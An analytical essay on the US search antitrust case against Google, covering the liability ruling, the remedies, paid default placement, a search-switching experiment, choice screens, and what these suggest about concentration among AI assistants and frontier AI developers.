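# What Google's Search Monopoly Case Shows About Concentrated Power in Frontier AI

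## The Google search case and the question it raises for AI

*United States v. Google LLC* is an antitrust case about web search that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in October 2020. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search engines, which use an index of the web to answer queries on any subject. The ruling was based on contracts under which Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default, the one people use unless they change a setting. In September 2025 Mehta ordered remedies, some of which also apply to generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code and runs chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

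Mehta was concerned that Google could do in AI what it had done in search, though nobody in the case had accused it of monopolizing AI. The two industries are broadly similar. In both, a few very large companies reach people through phones and browsers and want large amounts of data. It is harder to say whether the similarities are deep enough to predict anything, and the answer depends on details of the case that summaries tend to omit.

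### From the complaints to the appeals

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on October 20, 2020, and about two months later 38 more states and territories filed a second, somewhat broader complaint, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Mehta joined the two cases for trial and split the proceedings into a liability phase and a remedies phase. The states had argued that Google mistreated specialized sites such as Expedia and OpenTable in its results, but Mehta found before trial that this had not harmed competition in the markets they proposed. He also ruled for Google on the parts of the federal complaint that concerned its voice assistant. The claims left for trial were mostly about Google's contracts.

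The trial ran from September 12 to November 16, 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) reports 48 live witnesses and 4,598 exhibits. The brief is one party's account, though it cites the court's findings almost line by line. According to the brief, the record closed in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So the liability phase covered the market before ChatGPT, and no witness at the trial testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines. On August 5, 2024, Mehta ruled that "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its ..."

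AI had become central to the case by the remedies hearing, which ran from April 22 to May 9, 2025. The first witness described it as a budding competitive threat to Google. The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for search placement, under a judgment lasting up to ten years. Google proposed a three-year ban on exclusive contracts that would also cover the Gemini app. On September 2, Mehta decided on a six-year term. He barred exclusive contracts and told Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let the company keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. The ban covers Gemini and also Google Assistant, which had dropped out of the liability case in 2023. Mehta entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025.

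Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on January 16, 2026, and the Justice Department and the states followed on February 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, wrote that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to." The federal government and the states that joined its brief no longer seek the sale of Chrome, only the ban on payments that Mehta refused. In October the two sides jointly asked the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, for priority and for argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of the Justice Department's October 21 brief, the court had not scheduled argument. Bloomberg Law's *Google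 to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) estimates that the D.C. Circuit takes about a year to rule after a notice of appeal. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027. Until then the liability ruling stands, though the appeals court could overturn it.

### What counts as monopolization

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 does not forbid a company from being large, or even from being a monopolist. This matters for AI, where complaints about concentration are often about size.

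Market power is the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make it unprofitable. Many firms have a little market power, but monopoly power is enough to control prices or keep competitors out of a defined market. A company monopolizes when it gains or keeps monopoly power by excluding rivals, rather than growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historical accident," in the court's words. A company that attracts nine-tenths of users by inventing the best search engine has broken no law, but it would break the law if it then blocked the routes through which a rival could reach those users.

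To decide whether a company has monopoly power, courts first define the market by asking which products people treat as reasonably interchangeable. Google argues that specialized sites compete with it, since a person who wants a hotel can go straight to Expedia. Mehta found that such sites complement general search, because people who use them more also use general search engines more. With those sites excluded, Google had 89% of the US market for general search services and nearly 95% on mobile devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Bing, in second place, had about 6% of queries. Mehta concluded that Google had monopoly power based on its market share, the high costs of entry, and its control of distribution.

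The advertising findings show that whether a company has monopoly power can depend on how the market is defined. Google had an 88% share of general search text ads, the ones that resemble ordinary results. It had raised their prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering what competitors charged, which is a very direct sign of monopoly power. But Mehta also recognized a wider market for all search advertising, which included those same ads, and there he found no monopoly power. The claim that a company "dominates AI" also depends on the market chosen, because its share would be very different in chatbots for the public, models that businesses rent, and the chips that run them.

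Once a court finds that a company has monopoly power, it examines the company's conduct. Exclusive contracts are not illegal in themselves, even for a monopolist, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief, in Google Search Antitrust* (2025) explains. The plaintiffs have to show that the contracts harmed competition. Mehta found that Google's contracts closed about half of the search market to rivals (antitrust lawyers call this foreclosure), denied rivals the volume of queries and data a search engine needs, and gave other companies less reason to invest in search. Google then had to show offsetting benefits, but the evidence did not persuade Mehta.

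The states also complained that Google had added features for its own ad platform, but not for Microsoft's, to a tool for managing advertising campaigns. Mehta rejected this claim, holding that Google had no duty to deal with its rival and that, in any case, the states had not shown harm to competition. In general, then, Section 2 stops a monopolist from obstructing its competitors but does not make it help them. Google must now share data only because the court ordered it as a remedy for a violation.

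### Who builds, distributes and supplies frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available ones come from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind, and they often publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so that others can run them. People mostly use these models through AI assistants, products that answer questions or carry out tasks. The developers offer assistants through their own apps and websites, but Apple, Samsung, Microsoft and Google decide what comes preinstalled on phones and computers. Businesses often buy access to models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also rent developers much of the computing power they use for training. Nvidia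 designs most of the specialized AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the advanced ones.

Google appears at every level of this map. It builds a frontier model, owns Chrome and the Android operating system, designs AI chips, and rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor in which it has also invested. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. Google also invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and published it in 2017. But OpenAI was the first to turn the design into a chatbot with a mass public, which suggests that a head start does not guarantee a lasting lead. By September 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have searched for, though Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that month that chatbots were "not yet close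 to replacing" search engines.

### Three kinds of power

People who worry about the power of AI companies are often worried about different things, and the search case bears on them unequally.

Section 2 deals with power over a market, which shows in prices, in quality, and in whether new companies can enter. All of Mehta's findings against Google concern this kind of power.

Power over what people learn is the ability to shape which facts, sources and opinions reach them. A search engine has some of this power because it orders the results, and an AI assistant may have more because it writes the answer itself. The subject came up once in the lawsuit, when the plaintiffs asked that website publishers be able to keep their pages out of Google's search index and out of the training of its AI models. Mehta refused, saying the request was unrelated to Google's unlawful acts. His refusal did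 not mean he approved of how Google treats publishers, since a court in a Section 2 case can remedy only the harm caused by the violation.

Power over the technology itself means control over what the most capable systems can do, who may use them, and when to hold one back. A company that kept its best model internal and sold nothing could have a great deal of this power without any market power. A company can also use market power without gaining control over technology. When Google used its market power to raise the price of text ads, it gained control only over advertisers' budgets.

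Power concentration, the gathering of control over important decisions by a few people or organizations, can involve any of these. The distinction matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another or make it worse. Breaking a leading AI developer in two might well lower prices, but it would also leave two organizations able to build whatever the original could.

### The inference from search to AI

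The argument that the search case invites can be put in five lines:

1. Defaults steer users, because most people stay with whatever service their phone or browser came with.
2. User data compound the lead: more users yield more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users.
3. A few companies control the key inputs that a challenger would need.
4. Legal remedies come too late to matter, or are too weak.
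5. So frontier AI will concentrate as search did.

Mehta's findings directly support the claims about defaults and data in search. About half of US queries went through search access points (places where a user can start a search, such as a browser's address bar) that Google's contracts covered. Another 20% came through user-downloaded copies of Chrome, which also defaults to Google. These figures can't by themselves separate habit from preference, since many of those people would have picked Google anyway. Google argues on appeal that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square," saying that Apple and Mozilla chose the search engine that gave their users the best experience and earned them the most ad revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

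The claim about remedies is less settled, even for search, though the delay is clear. Nearly four years passed between the first complaint and the liability ruling, and more than five between the complaint and the judgment. In late October 2026 the parties were still disputing in the trial court how to carry out the judgment. Google told the court that enforcers wanted measures beyond anything it had imagined, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

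Opinions differ on whether the remedies are too weak. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found that Google broke the law and let it keep its competitive weapons. The other judge, Leonie Brinkema in Virginia, declined in September 2026 to break up Google's advertising-technology business. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side in both cases, but Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* also counts federal enforcers as "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies. In their appeal of the search judgment, quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states complain that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

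However, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* presents the same remedies as a victory, and Google found the orders on data sharing and syndication (supplying rivals with its own search results and ads) burdensome enough to ask for a pause. The order also reached AI assistants while they were still new, whereas it reached search only after more than a decade of unlawful contracts.

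The premises are not equally important. Defaults and data reinforce each other because placement brings queries, queries bring data and revenue, and revenue pays for more placement. If either defaults or data doesn't play this role in AI, the cycle breaks down. Control of inputs doesn't depend on this cycle, because if only a handful of companies can get the chips and the money, the industry will be concentrated whatever users do with their settings.

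The conclusion is also a stronger claim than it may sound, because search ended with one company holding about 90% of the market. An industry of three or four strong rivals would be concentrated too, but not in the way search is. The five lines are about power over a market, and the search case does not supply the further premises needed to extend them to power over what people learn or over the technology itself.

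## How paid default placement protected Google's search engine

When an iPhone owner searches from Safari's address bar, the search goes to Google because Apple made Google the default. The owner can switch to Bing or DuckDuckGo, but has to find the right menu in the phone's settings first.

Default agreements often come with other arrangements, such as preloading and exclusivity. Preloading means that an app is installed before the phone is sold. A phone can have several preloaded search apps, but an address bar has only one default search engine. Exclusivity means that a device maker agrees not to preload or promote competing search engines. A company needs no contract to make its search engine the default in its own browser, as Google does in Chrome and Microsoft does with Bing in Edge.

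It is harder to tell whether people use Google because it is the default or because they think it is the better product. Someone who uses the Google search that came with their phone may prefer it, may never have thought about it, may find changing the settings too much trouble, or may wrongly believe that the alternatives are terrible. The trial evidence showed much more clearly that Google had secured the defaults for itself than which of these reasons kept people using it.

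### Three kinds of contract

Mehta found in his 2024 liability ruling that Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Google made these payments under two of the three kinds of contract in the case. The third kind involved no payment but was just as important on Android phones.

Browser agreements are the simplest. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, and Apple's share of the advertising revenue from those searches is 36%, according to testimony at the trial. Mehta put the payment for 2022 at about $20 billion, nearly double the figure for 2020. The deal allows Apple to list other search engines in a menu, which it does, but Google would pay only for full default placement. When Apple asked in 2007 to be free to offer users a choice, Google replied that it would share no revenue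 without default placement. A later version of the agreement also required Apple to keep its own search suggestions in Siri and the iPhone's Spotlight search substantially similar to what they had been, which limited how many searches Apple could answer itself. Mozilla has a comparable agreement for Firefox and depends on it for most of its income.

Anyone may build a phone on the open-source version of Android without Google's permission, but a phone without Google's Play Store is nearly impossible to sell in the United States. To get the store, a manufacturer must sign Google's Mobile Application Distribution Agreement. The license is free, but it requires the manufacturer to preload 11 Google apps, including Chrome and the Google search app, and to put Google's search widget on the home screen. The agreement lets manufacturers add a rival's search widget next to Google's, but they didn't,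 partly because two search boxes make a screen look cluttered and buyers complain about phones that arrive full of duplicate apps. Even Microsoft shipped its own Android phone, the Surface Duo, with Google's apps.

Revenue share agreements removed any remaining reason for phone makers and carriers to try a rival search engine. Google paid Samsung, Motorola, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile a portion of its search revenue from their devices, on condition that those devices carried no competing general search engine. The app agreement separately ensured that the phones carried Google. A manufacturer could legally try Bing on one model, but it would give up the payments for that model.

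The restrictions also affected products that were not really search engines. The startup Branch Metrics built software that searched inside the apps on a person's phone. Its founder testified that Samsung and the carriers were interested but made Branch remove features, such as links to the web, that might have breached their contracts with Google.

### What half of the market means

Mehta found that the contracts covered about half of US search queries. Apple's agreement alone accounted for roughly 28% of all US queries, the Android contracts for about 19%, and the contracts with Firefox and other browsers for about 2%. Much of the case therefore rested on Google's deal with Apple. In the narrower market for search text ads, Mehta put the foreclosed share at 45%.

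Google objected that these figures counted millions of people who would have used Google anyway, and that the right measure was how many searches would have moved to a rival without the contracts. Mehta instead measured how much of the market the contracts covered. That makes sense legally, because the question is whether enough of the market stays open for a competitor to reach a workable size. But the figures then show only how much of the market rivals could not bid for separately.

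Bing's share of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, suggests how much defaults affect which search engine people use. Bing gets about 80% of searches on Edge, compared with about 6% in the market as a whole. Google argued that people who prefer its search engine leave Edge for Chrome, so those who remain are an unusual group. This must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Google's overall share also rose from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, while Microsoft was spending heavily on Bing. That is weaker evidence, because searching also shifted in those years to phones, where Google's share is higher.

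The most persuasive estimate of how much defaults matter came from Google. In 2020 its staff projected that if Apple replaced Google as the default, Google would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads, worth $28 billion to $33 billion in net revenue. Google prepared this estimate to guide its own business and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of defaults. The size of the projected loss shows that Google did not expect nearly everyone to switch back quickly.

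### Apple's incentives and Neeva's failure

Apple was the company best placed to challenge Google. It had the money, a famous brand, and control over the default search engine on every iPhone. It had also hired Google's former head of search, John Giannandrea, in 2018 and was already crawling the web to supply answers for Siri.

The revenue share made it more expensive for Apple to enter the search market. In addition to the usual cost of building a product, Apple would lose Google's payments, which were almost pure profit and equaled 17.5% of its operating profit in 2020. In a 2018 internal analysis, Apple estimated that breaking with Google would cost it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years. Mehta concluded that the payments had given Apple a strong reason not to compete.

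Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated the deal, gave other reasons for staying out of search in a December 2024 declaration to the court. He said that a search engine would take billions of dollars and many years to build, that AI was changing search too quickly to make this a safe investment, and that Apple did not want to run the targeted advertising business needed to pay for it. Apple had $20 billion a year at stake in the case, so his reasons deserve some skepticism. But they are plausible, and Apple might well have stayed out of search even if Google had paid it nothing.

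Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded Neeva in 2019 to offer an ad-free search engine paid for by subscriptions. Neeva built its own index of the web and used AI models to make up for having little user data. It could not get a default placement because the good positions were taken and it had no advertising revenue to share. People who wanted Neeva had to install an extension or change their settings, and many gave up before finishing. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and the data company Snowflake bought what remained.

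Mehta treated Neeva as an example of how closed distribution had kept a capable newcomer from reaching users. Neeva's founders gave a similar account when they shut down, writing that they had found it easier to persuade people to pay than to get them to try a new search engine. They also blamed the economic climate, and charging for something a competitor gives away is risky. Neeva might well have failed even with fair access to phones and browsers, though more people would have used it first.

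### Why the richer bidder wins

Google often says it won its contracts in open competition. A simple example with invented numbers shows why the outcome of such a competition can be certain from the start.

Suppose a phone maker auctions the default search engine position on devices that produce 1 billion searches a year. Companies A and B have equally good search engines, but A has more advertisers bidding for space, so it earns 4 cents per search while B earns 2.5 cents. If everyone sticks with the default, the position is worth $40 million a year to A and $25 million to B. B can't bid more than $25 million without losing money, so A can win by offering slightly more than that and keep almost $15 million.

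A still outbids B when many users are loyal to A. Suppose 60% of people would go back to A even if B were the default. Then only 400 million searches are at stake, worth $16 million to A and $10 million to B, so A can still bid more. A may also be protecting profits elsewhere. Suppose B would use the extra searches to become a more serious competitor, which would cost A another $5 million a year in other markets. A should then be willing to bid up to $21 million for searches that bring in only $16 million, with the extra $5 million being a payment to keep B small.

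B's only option is to bid more than the searches are worth today, hoping they will make it a stronger company later. Microsoft could afford to do this and tried repeatedly to win Safari for Bing. Cue testified that no price Microsoft could have offered would have persuaded Apple to switch. He said Bing was not good enough, which helped Google's argument about quality. His testimony also helped the plaintiffs, because an auction that the second-largest company in the industry can't win at any price puts little pressure on the winner.

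### An experiment with switching

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to study why people stay with Google. In the spring of 2024, they recruited Americans from an online survey panel, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engines they used. The main results cover the 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. All of them used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop computer, and 96% initially used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

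| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change browser bookmarks | No change in search engine use |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default, then walked them through the setting | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose again | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of the switchers then chose to keep Bing |
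| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of their searches after two months |

The active choice result is evidence against the view that Google's users are captive. When the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, with the settings page open and instructions for changing it, almost none wanted to switch. Of the small group who started with Bing, 14% moved to Google when asked to choose.

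But the only important difference between the switch bonus group and the active choice group was that the switch bonus group had used Bing for two weeks. That experience led a third of those who had switched for $10 to stay with Bing, even though they could have gone back to Google for free. In a follow-up survey, 66% of those who had actively decided to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

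For half of the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so that the worst link on each page came first. This roughly canceled out the improvement in people's opinion of Bing's links, which means that Google users had started the experiment expecting Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones. In an article for ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy, Allcott and colleagues write that Google is better than Bing, but that consumers overestimate by how much.

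The default change group's results suggest that inattention also keeps people on a default search engine. Four weeks after the start, Bing had 40% of this group's searches, counting people who had refused the offer, compared with 22% in the switch bonus group. Unlike the switch bonus group, the default change group had received no prompt to choose again. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered, and 38% said they preferred Bing. The researchers estimate that about a third of all users never pay attention to the default setting.

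So the default works mostly by keeping people from finding out what the alternative is like, and rarely by holding them to a search engine they know they dislike. Someone who has never used Bing has no reason to look for it in a menu. This fits what Neeva's founders said about how hard it is to get anyone to try something new.

The researchers then used their estimates to simulate the US desktop market as a contest between Google and Bing, with Google starting at 89%. Making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's share to 50%. It would also leave consumers worse off by about $73 per person per year, because many inattentive people would keep using a search engine they like less, some of them much less. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then showing people a screen asking them to choose would cut Google's share to 74%, with almost no harm to consumers.

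The $73 estimate is imprecise because it depends on how strongly the most devoted users are assumed to prefer Google, and it rises to about $110 under a less restrictive assumption. It also leaves out possible improvements over time, such as lower advertising prices or more investment in search by companies that gained a chance to attract users. It is best read as the short-run cost of moving people to a product they did not ask for.

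There are also reasons for caution in applying any of this to the lawsuit. The experiment left out phones, where Google's most valuable contracts apply and where changing a setting may be harder. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10. Most importantly, nearly all of the Google users were on Chrome, where Google owns the default and pays nobody for it. The study tests the power of defaults, which is what the contracts bought, but it does not test the contracts. Even so, its simulated loss for Google on Chrome, about 45% of searches, is not wildly different from the 60% to 80% that Google's own staff feared losing on Apple devices. (Microsoft supplied some of the data, three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted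 for Google in litigation.)

### Choice screens in Europe and Russia

A choice screen asks people to select a search engine when they set up a device or browser. It is an appealing remedy because it removes the default without replacing it with another. In 2018 the European Commission ruled that Google had used Android to protect its search engine, and Google later began showing a choice screen on new Android phones in Europe. For the first year and a half, until 2021, Google auctioned places on the screen to its rivals. The auction favored companies that earned a lot per user over ones that people might have liked more.

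According to Allcott and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo on European and Russian remedies found that the European choice screen changed market shares little. This is consistent with the results from the active choice group. In the simulation, a choice screen in Chrome would lower Google's share of US desktop searches by only 1.3 percentage points. Putting the screen in every browser, including Edge, might even help Google slightly, because some Edge users who would rather switch stay with Microsoft's default, Bing.

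The result was different in Russia, where Google settled with the competition authority in 2017 and gave Android users a choice of search engines that included Yandex, the country's leading one. By Yandex's own figures, its share of searches on Android phones rose from less than 40% to more than half within about two years.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that Russians already knew Yandex. It was the most popular search engine on Russian computers and had a reputation for handling Russian well. Few Europeans were as familiar with Ecosia or DuckDuckGo. A choice screen lets people act on opinions they already have, so where people already think Google is best, it will mostly confirm Google's position. Mehta declined to order choice screens in 2025, partly because nobody had shown that they increase competition between search engines.

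### Google's case that it won on quality

Google's main defense has been that it succeeded because its search engine was better. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company's latest brief to the appeals court: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." On this view, the payments were ordinary business, like a food company paying a supermarket for good shelf space.

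A lot of evidence supports the factual part of this argument. Judge Mehta himself found that Google had long been the best search engine, especially on phones. When Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's US default in 2014, many users switched back to Google. Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017.

Mehta ruled that the quality of Google's search engine did not excuse the contracts. Under the standard the D.C. Circuit set in its 2001 decision against Microsoft, the plaintiffs had to show that the contracts were reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly, not that Bing or another rival would have beaten Google without them. This standard is fairly easy to meet, for good reason. Nobody can know how a decade of competition would have turned out if it never took place, and a stricter test would favor the companies that had shut out their rivals most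 thoroughly.

He also doubted that quality was still keeping Google dominant. Google had studied the effect of making its search results worse and concluded that even a significant drop in quality "would not result in a significant loss of revenues," according to his ruling, as quoted by Allcott and colleagues. A company facing serious competition can't usually expect that. The contracts weren't meaningfully open to competition either, because Google's partners had concluded that they could not afford to give up its payments. In his later remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said the agreements had effectively "froze[n]" the search industry.

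The experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of Google's market share comes from people preferring it. In a simulated market where everyone pays attention, knows how good both search engines are and can switch without effort, Google keeps 76% of US desktop searches, so it is right that most people would choose it. But Bing, its only large competitor, would have 24% of searches instead of its actual 11%, which would give it more than twice as many to sell advertising against and learn from.

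## Whether AI assistants can be locked in by defaults

In the search experiment, people stayed with Google partly because nothing prompted them to try anything else. Most people who use an AI assistant sought it out by downloading an app or typing in a web address, so they already know how to get a competitor's product the same way.

But phones now have default assistants too. Holding down a side button or saying a wake word such as "Hey Google" opens whichever assistant the phone maker has set up. Google pays to be the default assistant, much as it pays to be the default search engine. If the two positions are worth as much as each other, the first premise of the argument from search also applies to AI.

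### Deals for a place on the phone

In its 2025 remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a worldwide agreement between Google and Samsung that took effect that January. It runs through 2027 and renews for another year, with a chance to exit each year. To earn anything on a new phone, Samsung must preinstall the Gemini app and make Gemini the assistant that opens with the side key and the wake word. Phones with suitable hardware must also carry Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the device. Google pays Samsung a bounty for activated phones, a percentage of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue from them, and fixed monthly amounts that depend on how much people use Gemini.

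Gemini showed no ads at the time of the 2025 hearing, so Google was promising a share of advertising revenue that did not yet exist. It also agreed to fixed payments and bounties, which again favor the richer bidder because a company with Google's search profits can afford them more easily than a startup can. But Samsung is allowed to install other assistants alongside Gemini, assign them a different button or wake word, and put them on the home screen. Under the old search agreements, Samsung would have lost its payments for doing anything similar with Bing.

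Google also paid Motorola in 2024 to promote its services, including Gemini, and Motorola could not spend that money on marketing other companies' assistants. Under a separate deal, Motorola put the Gemini app on the home screen of four models and earned a bounty for subscriptions. Neither deal stopped Motorola from preloading competitors, and it agreed to preload Perplexity, a startup whose product answers questions and cites web sources. Perplexity got no place on the home screen and no wake word, which left it in a much weaker position than Gemini.

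Google's older search contracts left some doubt about whether phone companies could carry other assistants, and Motorola wanted this clarified. On April 17, 2025, days before the remedies hearing began, Google wrote to Motorola, AT&T and Verizon to waive the restrictions. The timing suggests that the lawsuit did more than competition to open these companies' phones to rival assistants. The 2025 judgment now bars exclusive deals for Gemini.

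Apple has made two different kinds of arrangement with AI developers. In December 2024 it began building ChatGPT into its devices in exchange for a share of revenue. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's own, including those behind a new version of Siri. Apple is the customer in the second agreement, and iPhone users talk to Siri, so Google gains a large buyer for its technology but not the direct relationship with users that a default provides.

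Microsoft and Meta can promote their assistants in their own products without a contract. Microsoft has built Copilot into its Edge browser and Bing, and Meta has put Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

| Arrangement | Payment | Exclusivity | Access to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Samsung | Google pays | None | Side key, wake word and on-device model |
| Google and Motorola | Google pays | None on preloading, but limits on the use of marketing money | Home screen of four models |
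| OpenAI and Apple | OpenAI shares revenue | None, according to both companies | Built into Apple's AI features |
| Google and Apple | Apple pays | None announced | Indirect, through Siri |
| Perplexity and Motorola | The court described none | None | Preloaded, away from the home screen |
| Microsoft's Copilot | Own product | None found by the court | Built into Edge and Bing |
| Meta AI | Own product | Meta barred rivals from WhatsApp in October 2025 | Built into Meta's apps |

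### ChatGPT's lead without a phone or browser

ChatGPT became the most popular assistant even though OpenAI had no phone, browser or operating system when it released the product. By the end of 2024, more than 100 million people were using ChatGPT every day, and OpenAI estimated its share of the US market that December at about 85%. Apple only began adding ChatGPT to its devices that month, so the Apple deal can't explain its lead.

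Microsoft and Meta have had the opposite experience. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and asked which one they relied on for each kind of task. About 35% had used Copilot in the past month, but only 4% used it for most of their tasks. For Meta AI the figures were 21% and 0.6%. Building an assistant into popular software evidently gets people to try it, and most of them then do their real work somewhere else. (Zou works at the company Profound and recruited the participants from an online panel, weighting the results to match the age and education of AI users.)

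Gemini is a better candidate for a default effect, since 77% had used it in the past month and 25% made it their main assistant. Google's distribution deals were in force by then, but its models had also become much better, and a survey can't separate the two effects. One hint that inertia plays a part is that people who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching costs but were also the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks. They may be like the people in the search experiment who never got round to switching back from Bing, or they may just be satisfied.

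ChatGPT's rise might not be repeatable, because it was the first product of its kind to reach a mass public and had no established default to displace. Its early growth also came mainly on computers, where a phone's side key makes no difference. Lorin Hitt, an economist who testified for Google, said most ChatGPT queries in the data he had seen came from desktops. Google's share of search is higher on phones than on computers, and default assistants could likewise gain a larger share on phones as people start using assistants to send messages or book taxis.

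OpenAI seems to want a device of its own. In July 2026, Apple sued it for allegedly stealing trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). Whatever the merits of the lawsuit, OpenAI's interest in hardware suggests it thinks phones and operating systems matter to its future.

Still, ChatGPT is no longer the only example of growth without defaults. Similarweb figures in Rijo (2026), *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, show that visits to the website of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, rose 540%. People going directly to the site accounted for 73.6% of its traffic, and paid traffic accounted for 0.46%. These figures cover only the website, so they exclude anyone who reached Claude through a preinstalled app, but Claude had hardly any such placements.

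### How concentrated the market is

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Because of the squaring, the largest company usually accounts for most of the score.

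OpenAI estimated ChatGPT's share at 85% for December 2024, Gemini's at 7% and Claude's at 3%, with Perplexity and Copilot making up the rest. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) of about 7,300. Google estimated daily queries for March 2025 at 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, 200 million for Meta AI, 140 million for Gemini, 75 million for Grok (xAI's assistant), 50 million for DeepSeek and 30 million for Perplexity. ChatGPT's share of those queries is 71%, and the index is about 5,250.

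Both scores are far above the threshold, and OpenAI's is not much below the score of roughly 8,000 for US general search. Yet Judge Mehta found in the same opinion that the generative AI field was "highly competitive."

He relied partly on testimony from an OpenAI executive and two Google executives, who had little reason to call the market uncompetitive. But he also cited evidence that is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek gained tens of millions of users within weeks of its launch. New companies could raise very large sums, and OpenAI had just announced $40 billion in funding. Developers kept overtaking one another on quality, and Google's models had no distinct advantage on technical benchmarks.

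A market can be concentrated and still contested, because the index measures how customers are divided at one moment, not how quickly they would leave. If ChatGPT's users could all move to an equally good product in an afternoon, OpenAI would risk losing them by raising prices or letting quality slip, even with 85% of the market. Google had little reason to worry about this in search, since its own research suggested that noticeably worse results would reduce its revenue only slightly. The useful evidence in AI is therefore whether market shares shift when competitors catch up.

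Competitors had largely caught up by 2025, and the usage figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile with one another.

| Measure | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate of the US market, December 2024 | 85% | About 7,300 |
| Google's estimate of daily queries, March 2025 | 71% | About 5,250 |
| Main assistant of US users, June 2026 | 58% | About 4,100 |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | 81% | 6,600 to 6,900 |
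| US general search, 2020 (Google) | 89% | About 8,000 |

The June 2026 row comes from Zou's survey, which counts each person once. The firm Graphite estimated the September row from Similarweb data, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That estimate counts every website visit and app session, so someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day counts as much as twenty people who open it once. It also leaves out Meta AI and Copilot. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that, by another measure, ChatGPT had lost its majority by June, though it still had over a billion monthly users.

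Each row of the table measures something different, so the rows don't form a trend. Google's March 2025 figures are more comparable with Graphite's if Meta AI is removed. ChatGPT then has 80% of queries and the index is about 6,570, almost the same as in September 2026. Queries and sessions are different measures, and Google's list lacked Claude, but ChatGPT still seems to have kept roughly the same share of total activity through eighteen months in which several competitors offered models about as good.

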